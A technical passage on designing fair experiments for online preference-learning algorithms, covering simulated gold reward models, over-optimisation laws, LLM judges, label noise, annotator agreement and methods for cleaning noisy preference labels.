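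For online labelling, steps 2 to 4 become a loop in which the gold model labels whichever pairs the algorithm selects. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built a human-feedback simulator of this kind. They fitted a reward model based on Gemini Pro to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where it agreed with about 75% of held-out human labels. In each round, an algorithm received 32 prompts, generated 100 candidate responses to each with the much smaller Gemini Nano, and sent two responses per prompt to the simulator. The simulator converted each pair's scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew a label from it.

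The algorithms differed mainly in how they chose the two responses. The best was double Thompson sampling, which keeps an ensemble of reward models, picks one at random and takes its top-scoring response, then repeats this for the second. With about 3,000 labels, it matched what randomly chosen pairs achieved with 30,000.

These experiments kept Gemini Nano fixed and used the learned reward model to select the best of 100 responses, which keeps the KL divergence from Gemini Nano below about 3.6. The comparison therefore takes little compute, and the selected responses stay fairly similar to those the simulator was trained on, but this setup leaves out the difficulties of training a policy. Asghari and colleagues later trained the policy too, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

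A gold model's scores count as correct within the experiment, so the results can't reveal its mistakes. The model was trained on recorded responses and may score new ones badly. If it does, the algorithm that ranks first could be the one that best exploits those errors.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy's score but lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The policy learns to write longer answers and keeps lengthening them after the extra length stops helping.

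They found that the gold score rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gains in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. If $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, and falls back to zero at $d = 4$. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

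If an experimenter stops two online algorithms after the same number of steps, one may therefore be before its peak and the other past it. Comparing them at equal KL divergence instead is fair only if they optimise in similar ways. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar improvement.

Very small label budgets are also a problem because proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 preference labels. The threshold may differ for newer models, but an online comparison that stops at 1,000 labels should first show that its proxies have learned something.

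Fresh labels should reduce over-optimisation because they correct the proxy on the responses the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues derived a prediction that, in reinforcement learning, dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the rounds' distances add up to $d$. They did not test the prediction, and it cannot hold as $k$ grows without limit.

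### How the gain depends on the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The reasoning treats optimisation as picking the best response from a random sample. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ responses beats the average by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, so no one can use it to do better than the best of those $2M$. The KL limit also restricts the choice, since picking the best of $n$ responses requires a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$. The lower of the two limits determines the gain.

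To test how peak gold score depends on $M$, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from the 2025 Arena release and generated 600 responses to each. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the support for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ comes mainly from the theory and the two larger proxies, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

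If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 2,000 labels to 20,000 would raise it by only 14%. An online algorithm that needs a tenth of the labels could therefore have only a small lead in final score, which a few noisy runs could easily hide. It makes sense to report both the score at a given number of labels and the number of labels each algorithm needs to reach a given score. Under the same law, pushing the KL divergence well beyond $\log M$, which is about 10 for 20,000 labels, should add little and risks over-optimisation.

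A repeat of the experiment used noisy labels, drawn from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always favouring the higher score. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The same trend held but fitted slightly less well, explaining 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 96.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ now fitted marginally better, but the difference was not significant. The paper suggests that more labels are needed to average out the noise.

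All of these pairs were fixed in advance. The theory also assumes that pairs are chosen without information about rewards, but an exploring algorithm uses that information to choose them. The law is best used as a baseline for how much labels help without exploration.

### Borrowing a reward model trained on other data

An experimenter can skip the fitting step by downloading a reward model that somebody else trained on human preferences, as Aouad and colleagues did. Dong and colleagues chose the related option of pooling several datasets and training one oracle on all of them.

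They trained two oracles, both based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One was a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores each response separately. The other was a pairwise preference model, which reads both responses and predicts "A" or "B". If these answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the model's estimate of the chance that A is better is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. They randomised the order of the responses during training so that the model would not learn to favour a position. On RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, the two were about equally accurate on chat, but the pairwise model was much more accurate on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%).

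They still used the reward model to label data, partly because it can rank eight responses with eight scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 verdicts. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for DPO. Each pair appears as one label in the training data, but the oracle had to score eight responses to produce it, so a comparison with a fixed label budget should count all eight scores.

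The choice of oracle had a large effect. When the team replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, the final policy's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 31.3% to 20.7%. Their offline DPO baseline scored 22.5%, so changing the oracle reversed the ranking of online and offline training on this benchmark. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the online policy stayed slightly ahead. UltraRM-13B has a stronger bias towards long responses, and the policy trained with it wrote responses about 14% longer.

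### Asking a language model to judge

A language-model judge needs no preference data. The experimenter gives it the prompt, the two responses and some instructions, and it returns either a choice between the responses or a score for each. It is the easiest oracle to adapt to a new question, because changing what counts as better only requires changing the instructions.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) introduced simulated annotators built this way, on the assumption that the judge is much more powerful than the models under test. Its annotators agreed well with human ones and shared some of their biases, including a preference for longer outputs and for lists. They also had biases that the human annotators did not.

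The best hyperparameters also differed between simulated and human feedback. An algorithm tuned on a judge's labels may therefore need retuning before it is used with human feedback. If one algorithm is much more sensitive to its hyperparameters than another, careful tuning on the judge's labels will make the more sensitive one look better than it would with human feedback.

A weak judge can do worse than random guessing, which would get 50% of pairwise comparisons right. When simply prompted to judge, the Llama 3 model on which Dong and colleagues built their oracles got 93.6% of RewardBench's ordinary chat comparisons right, but only 44.3% of the hard ones. Judges also tend to favour the response in a particular position. Asking for each verdict twice, with the responses swapped, exposes this bias but doubles the number of judgements.

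### Scoring a pool of responses in advance

An experimenter can also generate many responses to each prompt, have a judge score all of them, and store the scores. Algorithms then choose pairs from these responses, and the stored scores provide the labels.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) generated responses to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts with each of 30 open models, which gave 1.8 million responses and 26 million possible pairs. A judge rated each response on the same four qualities and 1-to-5 scale as in UltraFeedback, and the response with the higher average in each pair was preferred. Building this pool takes considerable computation upfront, but every algorithm can then use it and get the same label for the same pair. If the judge gives only whole-number ratings, the averages can take just 17 values, so some of the 30 responses to each prompt must tie.

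Double Thompson sampling, which performed best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, did worse here than choosing pairs at random. DPO training on the pairs it selected raised the average benchmark score by 0.023, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Pairing a response predicted to be very good with one predicted to be very bad raised the score by 0.127. Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling often compares two strong responses, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

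The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. In the simulator, a reward model had to find the best of 100 responses from one model, and comparisons between strong candidates help with that. The pool experiment used the selected pairs to train new policies and reward models, then tested these on general benchmarks. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling both did much better with the IPO training loss than with DPO, provided the dataset was large.

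A pool is therefore good for comparing rules that choose pairs for a dataset. It is much less useful for studying online training, because the responses come from 30 other models and do not change as the policy improves. Adding the policy's new responses would fix this, but someone would have to score them during the run.

### Replaying recorded labels

Replay keeps a round only if the algorithm picks the logged pair, so it is practical only when the algorithm chooses from a fixed set of options.

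Even then, most rounds can be lost. Suppose each of 60,000 prompts has four responses, and the log contains a label for one randomly chosen pair per prompt. There are six possible pairs, so an algorithm keeps about 10,000 rounds. With 30 responses per prompt, there are 435 possible pairs, and it keeps about 138 rounds.

If some pairs were more likely to be logged than others, the experimenter also has to know each pair's probability of selection and give the less likely ones more weight, but nothing can recover pairs that had no chance of being logged.

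The Arena vote log allows a less wasteful version, in which the experimenter groups the votes by match-up and supplies the next unused vote each time the algorithm requests that match-up. The log has 1.8 million votes on 129 models, which form 8,256 possible match-ups, so the average match-up has about 218 votes available. Strict matching would leave only about 218 votes in total if every match-up were equally common. Grouping the votes this way assumes that preferences between two models stay constant over time and that the algorithm does not use the prompt.

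Tang and colleagues used a different procedure, in which they saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained on those pairs again. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, but training on them in random order generally gave little improvement over ordinary offline training. A saved run is therefore mainly useful for checking reproducibility.

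### Paying people to label during training

Live labelling is the only option that measures human preferences directly, but it is hard to afford at the scale a fair comparison requires. Since algorithms cannot share labels, testing five of them with three random seeds each and 20,000 labels per run takes 300,000 labels, nearly twice as many as HH-RLHF contains.

Scoring the results takes additional labels. An experimenter needs about 2,500 comparisons to measure one policy's win rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and good algorithms may differ by less than 1 point.

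Waiting time also affects which algorithms are practical. Asghari and colleagues update their models after every 64 labels, which means about 310 updates for 20,000 labels. If annotators took ten minutes to return each batch, the run would spend more than two days waiting. An algorithm that collects labels in a few large batches would hardly be delayed. Experiments with a simulator don't show this difference because it returns labels immediately.

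With a limited budget, it is usually better to train with a simulated oracle and save the human labels for checking that oracle and judging the final policies.

### Deterministic and sampled labels

A reward model gives two scores, which the experimenter still has to turn into a label. A deterministic oracle always prefers the response with the higher score. A sampled oracle draws the label at random, preferring $y_1$ with probability

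$$\sigma\big(s\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)$$

The number $s$ controls label quality. Labels are coin flips at $s = 0$ and become closer to deterministic as $s$ grows. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses $s = 1$ by default. It adopts this rule instead of flipping a fixed share of labels because people are more likely to make mistakes when two options are similar.

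Suppose that one response has a reward of 1 and the other 0. If an algorithm queries this pair 100 times, a deterministic oracle chooses the better response every time, while a sampled oracle with $s = 1$ chooses it about 73 times. The table shows how quickly this rate changes with the reward gap.

| Reward gap | Worse response wins, deterministic | Worse response wins, sampled | Sampled labels needed for a 95% chance that the majority is right |
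|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 47.5% | About 1,080 |
| 1 | 0% | 27% | 11 |
| 3 | 0% | 4.7% | 1 |

Deterministic labels favour algorithms that choose close pairs, because a single label shows which response is better however small the gap. With sampled labels, the same algorithms can use most of their labels on pairs where the outcome is nearly random. Deterministic labels also favour algorithms that treat every label as correct, since no label is wrong. Sampled labels favour algorithms that average over many comparisons, choose pairs with wide gaps, or limit how much they learn from any one pair, as IPO does.

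Sampled labels contain information about the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which deterministic labels lack. A deterministic oracle gives the same labels for a gap of 0.1 as for a gap of 3, so a proxy cannot learn how confident its predictions should be. Gao and colleagues used deterministic labels and had to rescale their proxies' scores to correct this. For the same reason, an algorithm that uses predicted preference probabilities to choose which pairs to have labelled may do badly with a deterministic oracle.

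Experiments on simulated robots suggest that the choice of labeler can change how well a method appears to work. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a benchmark whose simulated expert can answer with a chosen degree of randomness, give more weight to recent events, or make mistakes. Two of the methods tested performed well only when the expert made no errors, and got significantly worse as its preferences became more random.

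Experimenters who sample labels must also decide what happens when an algorithm repeats a question. Aouad and colleagues drew each label once and kept it, which resembles a single consistent annotator. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator draws a new label each time, and two draws for the same question agree only about 62% of the time, roughly the rate a reward gap of 1 would produce. They interpret this as asking a different person each time. Repeating a question therefore reduces noise if labels are redrawn, but wastes a query if they are fixed.

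Deterministic labels make results less variable; Gao and colleagues got noisier measurements when they sampled labels instead. A good compromise is to sample labels for training but compute win rates directly from the preference probabilities, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator. This removes unnecessary noise from the evaluation without making the algorithm's task unrealistically easy. Rerunning the experiment with deterministic labels then shows whether the ranking of algorithms depends on label noise.

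### The size and form of the oracle

An oracle should be much larger than the models that learn from it. The usual reason, given in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), is that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. If a proxy reward model were as large as the oracle and started from the same pretrained model, it might learn to copy the oracle almost perfectly. Over-optimisation would then nearly disappear from the experiment, along with any advantage for algorithms designed to prevent it.

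Experiments differ in the relative size of the gold model. Gao and colleagues' gold model was only twice the size of their largest proxy. The ratio was about 14 for Tang and colleagues and over 17 for Aouad and colleagues. Dong and colleagues used an oracle and a policy of the same size, but this matters less because they were building a model and tested it on outside benchmarks.

A gold model that is larger than the proxy may still share its errors if both come from the same family, so both may overrate the same response. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to people. Aouad and colleagues' set-up is better in this respect, because its gold model is based on Llama and its proxies on Qwen.

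A larger model also does not change the form of the preferences. If the oracle gives each response one score and draws labels from the Bradley–Terry model, the Bradley–Terry assumption holds exactly in the experiment. Algorithms whose reward models make that assumption therefore have the right form, while those that allow for other kinds of preference gain nothing from their flexibility and may need more data because of it.

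Real groups of people can violate the assumption even when each person satisfies it. If half of the annotators give three responses rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half choose at random, 69% overall will prefer the first response to the second, and 69% will prefer the second to the third. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 83% will prefer the first to the third, but only 74% will. A simulator that draws every label from a single set of scores therefore cannot fully represent a mixed group of annotators.

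Asghari and colleagues report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive. That may well hold for human labels too, but their simulator gives their reward models favourable conditions because both use the same Bradley–Terry form.

The remedy is to repeat the comparison with an oracle that does not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The oracle could be a pairwise preference model, like the gold model that Tang and colleagues used, or a set of reward models that rank responses differently, with one picked at random to supply each label. If an algorithm's lead disappears under either oracle, the lead probably depended on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

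## Checking the quality of the preference labels

An oracle fitted to recorded labels inherits their flaws. Researchers usually call these flaws "noise", which can mean mistakes, disagreements or near-ties. Suppose two annotators compare answers to "Why is the sky blue?" One of them may make a mistake, such as picking an answer that claims the sky reflects the sea. They may disagree because one wants two sentences and the other wants a full explanation. Or the answers may be so alike that either annotator might choose differently on another day.

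A label can be corrected only if it was a mistake. When annotators disagree because their preferences differ, the accurate record is the proportion who prefer each answer, such as 60% for the longer one, so deleting the minority's labels makes the data less accurate. When two answers are nearly tied, the proportion is close to 50%, so a single label carries almost no information, however careful the annotator was.

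*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual annotators' choices in two datasets that had been released with only the combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the unfiltered HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and noted the causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, were a cause in only 14% and 24%. The researchers didn't always agree on the causes, so these shares are rough, but most of the disagreement seems to be a matter of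 taste.

### Telling the three apart

The usual measure is agreement between annotators. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines it as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question, and computes it with and without ties.

 Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

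Two annotators who agree 73% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.46. For ratings on a graded scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. None of these measures distinguishes mistakes from differences of taste.

Repeat labelling can help explain why labels disagree. If the same person judges the same pair again a few weeks later and changes their mind, the change can't be due to a difference between people, so the pair was probably a near-tie or one of the judgements was a slip. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to scientific questions, measures this self-consistency separately from agreement between experts. Discussion can then help identify the slips. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed with each other, compared with 65%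 to 80% otherwise, though people may also abandon a real difference in taste after discussion.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response is a poor way to find near-ties. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 by withholding one annotator's judgement and predicting it from the others'. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher on pairs with strong preferences than on pairs with weak ones. Checking preference strength against the same annotations that produced the label is circular, and it gave 100% agreement at every strength.

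An experimenter can check a whole dataset without new labels by fitting several reward models and looking for pairs where they contradict the label or each other. But reward models can be confident about pairs that people are unsure about. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels. The response it scored higher got an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed, and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

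A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives a response a 70% chance of winning, annotators prefer that response about 70% of the time. With several annotators per pair, an experimenter can also check whether the model's predictions are close to 50% where annotators split evenly.

### Agreement in the main datasets

The figures in this table come from the datasets' own papers, except for MultiPref's, which Zhang and colleagues calculated.

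| Dataset | Judges compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Labellers and researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT comparisons | Labellers with one another | 73% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% |
| Arena | Visitors and experts | 73% to 83% |
| UltraFeedback and similar pairs | GPT-4 and individual annotators | 60%, counting ties |
| MultiPref | Annotators with one another | Weighted kappa of 0.27 |
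| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | Annotators with one another | Weighted kappa of 0.47 before filtering, 0.71 after |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Annotators with one another | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

These figures are hard to compare, partly because of ties. In *VisionArena* (2024), which collects votes on conversations about images, users and experts agreed 72% of the time without ties and 56% with them. UltraFeedback's 60% isn't worse than HH-RLHF's 63%, because Cui and colleagues allowed three verdicts, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 matched the majority of their three annotators 69% of the time. Only 100 of their 400 test pairs came from UltraFeedback itself.

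Filtering affects agreement scores even more. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations per response, kept the three that agreed best, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. This eliminated about half of all annotations. The higher kappa covers only the remaining annotations, and some of the increase must come from removing honest minority judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has the highest figure in the table, but its weighted kappa counts small differences on a graded scale as partial agreement, so it doesn't mean that annotators chose the same response 89% of the time.

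The pairs also differ in difficulty. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a person's, but only 65% when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy. Online algorithms mostly produce pairs from the same policy. Chiang and colleagues tested Arena's votes on comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, so their figures probably overstate the quality of the labels that an online experiment would get. They attribute most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors.

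Clear instructions raise agreement between annotators. *BeaverTails* (2023), a forerunner of PKU-SafeRLHF, replaced its overly simple criteria for harmful answers, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. It also required 90% agreement before accepting a batch. High agreement shows that annotators followed the same rule, but others may not share that rule. When *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter rule, many of the changed labels involved neutral factual material that could still help someone do harm. These changes were systematic, so they should not be treated as random errors.

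### What label noise costs

Suppose that noise flips each label with probability $p$. An algorithm with a true win rate of $w$ keeps its wins with probability $1-p$ and gains false wins from its losses with probability $p$, so its observed win rate is

$$(1-p)\,w + p\,(1-w) = p + (1-2p)\,w$$

At $p = 0.25$, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%. This halves the lead over 50%, so the experimenter needs about four times as many comparisons, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the lead. The last column shows roughly how many comparisons are needed for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%.

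| Labels flipped | A true 60% appears as | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 90 |
| 10% | 58% | 150 |
| 25% | 55% | 380 |
| 30% | 54% | 600 |
| 40% | 52% | 2,400 |

Agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of $p$. Two labellers who each make independent mistakes at rate $p$ agree with probability $1 - 2p(1-p)$. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, which would put $p$ at about 0.25. If the researchers never made mistakes, the crowdworkers' rate would be 0.37. Both estimates count every disagreement as a mistake, so the real rate is probably lower.

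Collecting several labels per pair reduces the noise, but is often a poor use of money. If each label is wrong with probability $p = 0.25$, the majority of three independent labels is wrong 16% of the time, which cuts the number of pairs needed by a little under half. Each pair needs three times as many labels, so the total cost rises by more than half. Repeated labels may help even less in practice. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, a smaller gain than this calculation suggests. To measure a win rate, it's better to label more pairs once and repeat only enough of them to estimate the noise.

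If the error rate $p$ is known, an experimenter can recover the true win rate by subtracting $p$ from the observed rate and dividing by $1-2p$. This assumes that wins and losses are equally likely to be mislabeled. If a judge dislikes one algorithm's style and mislabels 30% of its wins as losses, but only 10% of its losses as wins, a true win rate of 60% appears as 46%. Collecting more comparisons does not remove this bias.

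*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by estimating the two error rates separately. Its test on Arena votes used a random 10% of the human labels to calibrate a language-model judge, which then labeled the rest. Each match-up had 414 to 494 votes, so at most about 49 were used for calibration. If those votes split evenly between the two models, an error rate of 25% would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. A correction based on so few votes can remove bias but leaves considerable uncertainty.

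### Size, flipped labels and similar responses

An experimenter who can't pay for new labels can still learn something by corrupting the existing ones. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) corrupted the labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and Arena votes with the ties removed. They trained reward models on each dataset from four base models (OPT-350M, TinyLlama-1B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-7B-chat), then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

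Doubling the training set helped most on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it raised held-out accuracy by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. Reward models needed at least half of that dataset to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. Removing doubtful labels should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on HH-RLHF, but PKU-SafeRLHF has less data to spare. Larger base models gained less from extra data. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes hurt performance, and the best dataset depended on the task: UltraFeedback for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety.

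Next, they flipped a random share of the labels. Accuracy changed little until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. The table shows the share of peak held-out accuracy that remained with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
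| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave an accuracy of about 55%, so the model would lose about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Keeping 95% would leave 66.5%, a loss of less than a fifth of that advantage.

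The reward models also became much less confident as more labels were flipped, and the probability they gave to the preferred response moved towards 0.5. This follows from the formula for win rates. If 90% of people prefer a response and noise flips 30% of labels, 66% of the recorded labels will favour it. A model that fits those labels perfectly still ranks the two responses correctly, but it cannot give any response a probability above 0.70, even one that everyone prefers.

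In Shen and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the expected calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise made overconfident models less confident. This error is the average gap between predicted and actual win rates. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the average has no calibration error, so a low error is not evidence of good labels unless accuracy is also high.

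Confidence fell fastest on HH-RLHF and Arena. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that HH-RLHF's labels were already noisier, but near-ties could also explain it. Their third measure was how similar the two responses in each pair were, based on their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. HH-RLHF had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. Training only on dissimilar pairs, with the amount of data held constant, often helped the smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more. Responses with similar meanings also aren't always near-ties, since two solutions to a maths problem can be almost identical but end in different answers.

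### Why the policy can change when accuracy does not

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, while the policy also depends on how much higher. For example, two responses might be equally likely under the starting policy, with $\beta = 1$. If 90% of people prefer one of them, the reward gap is 2.2 and the best policy produces the better response 90% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, the learned gap shrinks to 0.66 and the resulting policy produces the better response only 66% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on this pair is 100% in both cases.

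Lowering $\beta$ would make up for some of this, but no single value restores every preference, because larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. A gap of 4.6, which corresponds to 99% of people preferring a response, falls to 0.83, or 18% of its original size, compared with 30% for the gap of 2.2.

Low confidence can also disrupt an online algorithm by making it skip too many pairs. Singhal and colleagues' algorithm skips a pair unless the reward model predicts a preference above about 0.71. With 30% of labels flipped, a perfectly fitted reward model would never predict a preference above 0.70, so the algorithm would skip every pair.

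Unlike Shen and colleagues, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained policies in *PLC-DPO*. They used six variants of DPO designed for noisy labels to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and compared each resulting policy with one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. With 5% of labels flipped, four of the six had win rates between 47% and 52%. With 30% flipped, the same four had win rates between 27% and 39%. The test used a single run and only 80 prompts, so small differences are unreliable, but a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance. These methods have no separate reward model, so policies trained with one might be less affected by flipped labels.

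### Estimates of how many labels are wrong

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated that 39.0% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, compared with 47.8% in SHP, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. They used Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label when a model trained on other examples confidently predicts a different one. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, so the percentages show how often a model's confident predictions differed from the labels.

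One reason to doubt the figure for HH-RLHF is that Pan and colleagues' method scores each response separately, while a preference label records only which response in a pair was better. They count 321,600 samples, about twice the number of training pairs, so it seems that each preferred response entered the test as "good" and each rejected one as "bad". Suppose four responses have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and annotators correctly prefer 2 to 1 and 4 to 3. A model that judges quality perfectly will rate the rejected 3 above the preferred 2. It may then flag the labels on those two responses as errors, half of the total, although the annotators made no mistakes. The three datasets with low estimates all come with ratings for individual responses, so they avoid this problem.

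Any estimate of this kind can count legitimate minority preferences as labeling errors. If 70% of annotators like detailed answers and 30% like short ones, a model will learn to predict the detailed answer and may flag the other 30% of labels. A low estimate also doesn't prove that the labels are good. GPT-4 applied fairly consistent standards to UltraFeedback, which makes the labels easy to predict, but individual people disagreed with them about 40% of the time. The estimate for HH-RLHF is close to the 37% disagreement between crowdworkers and researchers, but the two numbers measure very different things, so neither confirms the other.

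In the first release of UltraFeedback, a bug gave an overall score of 10 to many responses that should have received a 1. The company Argilla noticed the problem in 2023, and UltraFeedback's maintainers later corrected the scores. Older copies and datasets derived from them may still contain the error. Experimenters can avoid it by building pairs from the four separate ratings instead of the overall score.

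### Cleaning and correcting labels

Yeh and Li (2025) ran the broadest test of cleaning in *Clean First, Align Later*. They applied 13 methods to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and compared the results with training on the original data. Some methods used a language-model judge to find bad labels, some used reward models, and others used simple rules such as keeping only complex prompts.

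Only one method raised the average score from a separate gold reward model on all four datasets. It used six public reward models to rank the responses in each pair and removed the pairs where most of the rankings contradicted the label. On UltraFeedback, only three of the 13 methods raised the average score. GPT-4o nevertheless rated the responses obtained with each cleaned version as at least as good as those obtained with the original on more than half of the test prompts. This may be partly because the measure counts ties in favour of cleaning.

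Removing suspicious pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the six reward models rejected raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping their labels lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Flipping a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the rejected labels were already correct.

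These results are useful for training a model, but they are weaker evidence for cleaning the labels used to build an oracle. Reward models chose which pairs to keep, and another reward model scored the outcome, so cleaning may have succeeded partly by removing human preferences that reward models predict poorly. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without ground truth, they couldn't count the correct labels removed by mistake. An experimenter who cleans a dataset before fitting a gold model should therefore also run the comparison with a gold model fitted to the original labels.

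Other methods keep every pair and correct the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, which assumes a known flip rate $\epsilon$:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.25$, this is 1.5 times the ordinary loss minus half of the loss with the label reversed. On average, it equals the loss on clean labels. However, individual labels have more influence, and the formula cannot be used at $\epsilon = 0.5$ because the labels contain no information. It also needs an estimate of $\epsilon$, and using the 39% for HH-RLHF would make the correction far too large if most of those labels are legitimate.

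Cho and colleagues' own method, PLC-DPO, instead estimates separately for each pair whether the label is correct, flipped or a tie. It bases this estimate on the policy's current preferences and adjusts the loss accordingly. When they replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the same data was 68.5%, compared with 51.6% for a rival method that had no category for ties. PLC-DPO was much worse at recognising human disagreement. On MultiPref, the average weight it gave to a tie was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they disagreed.

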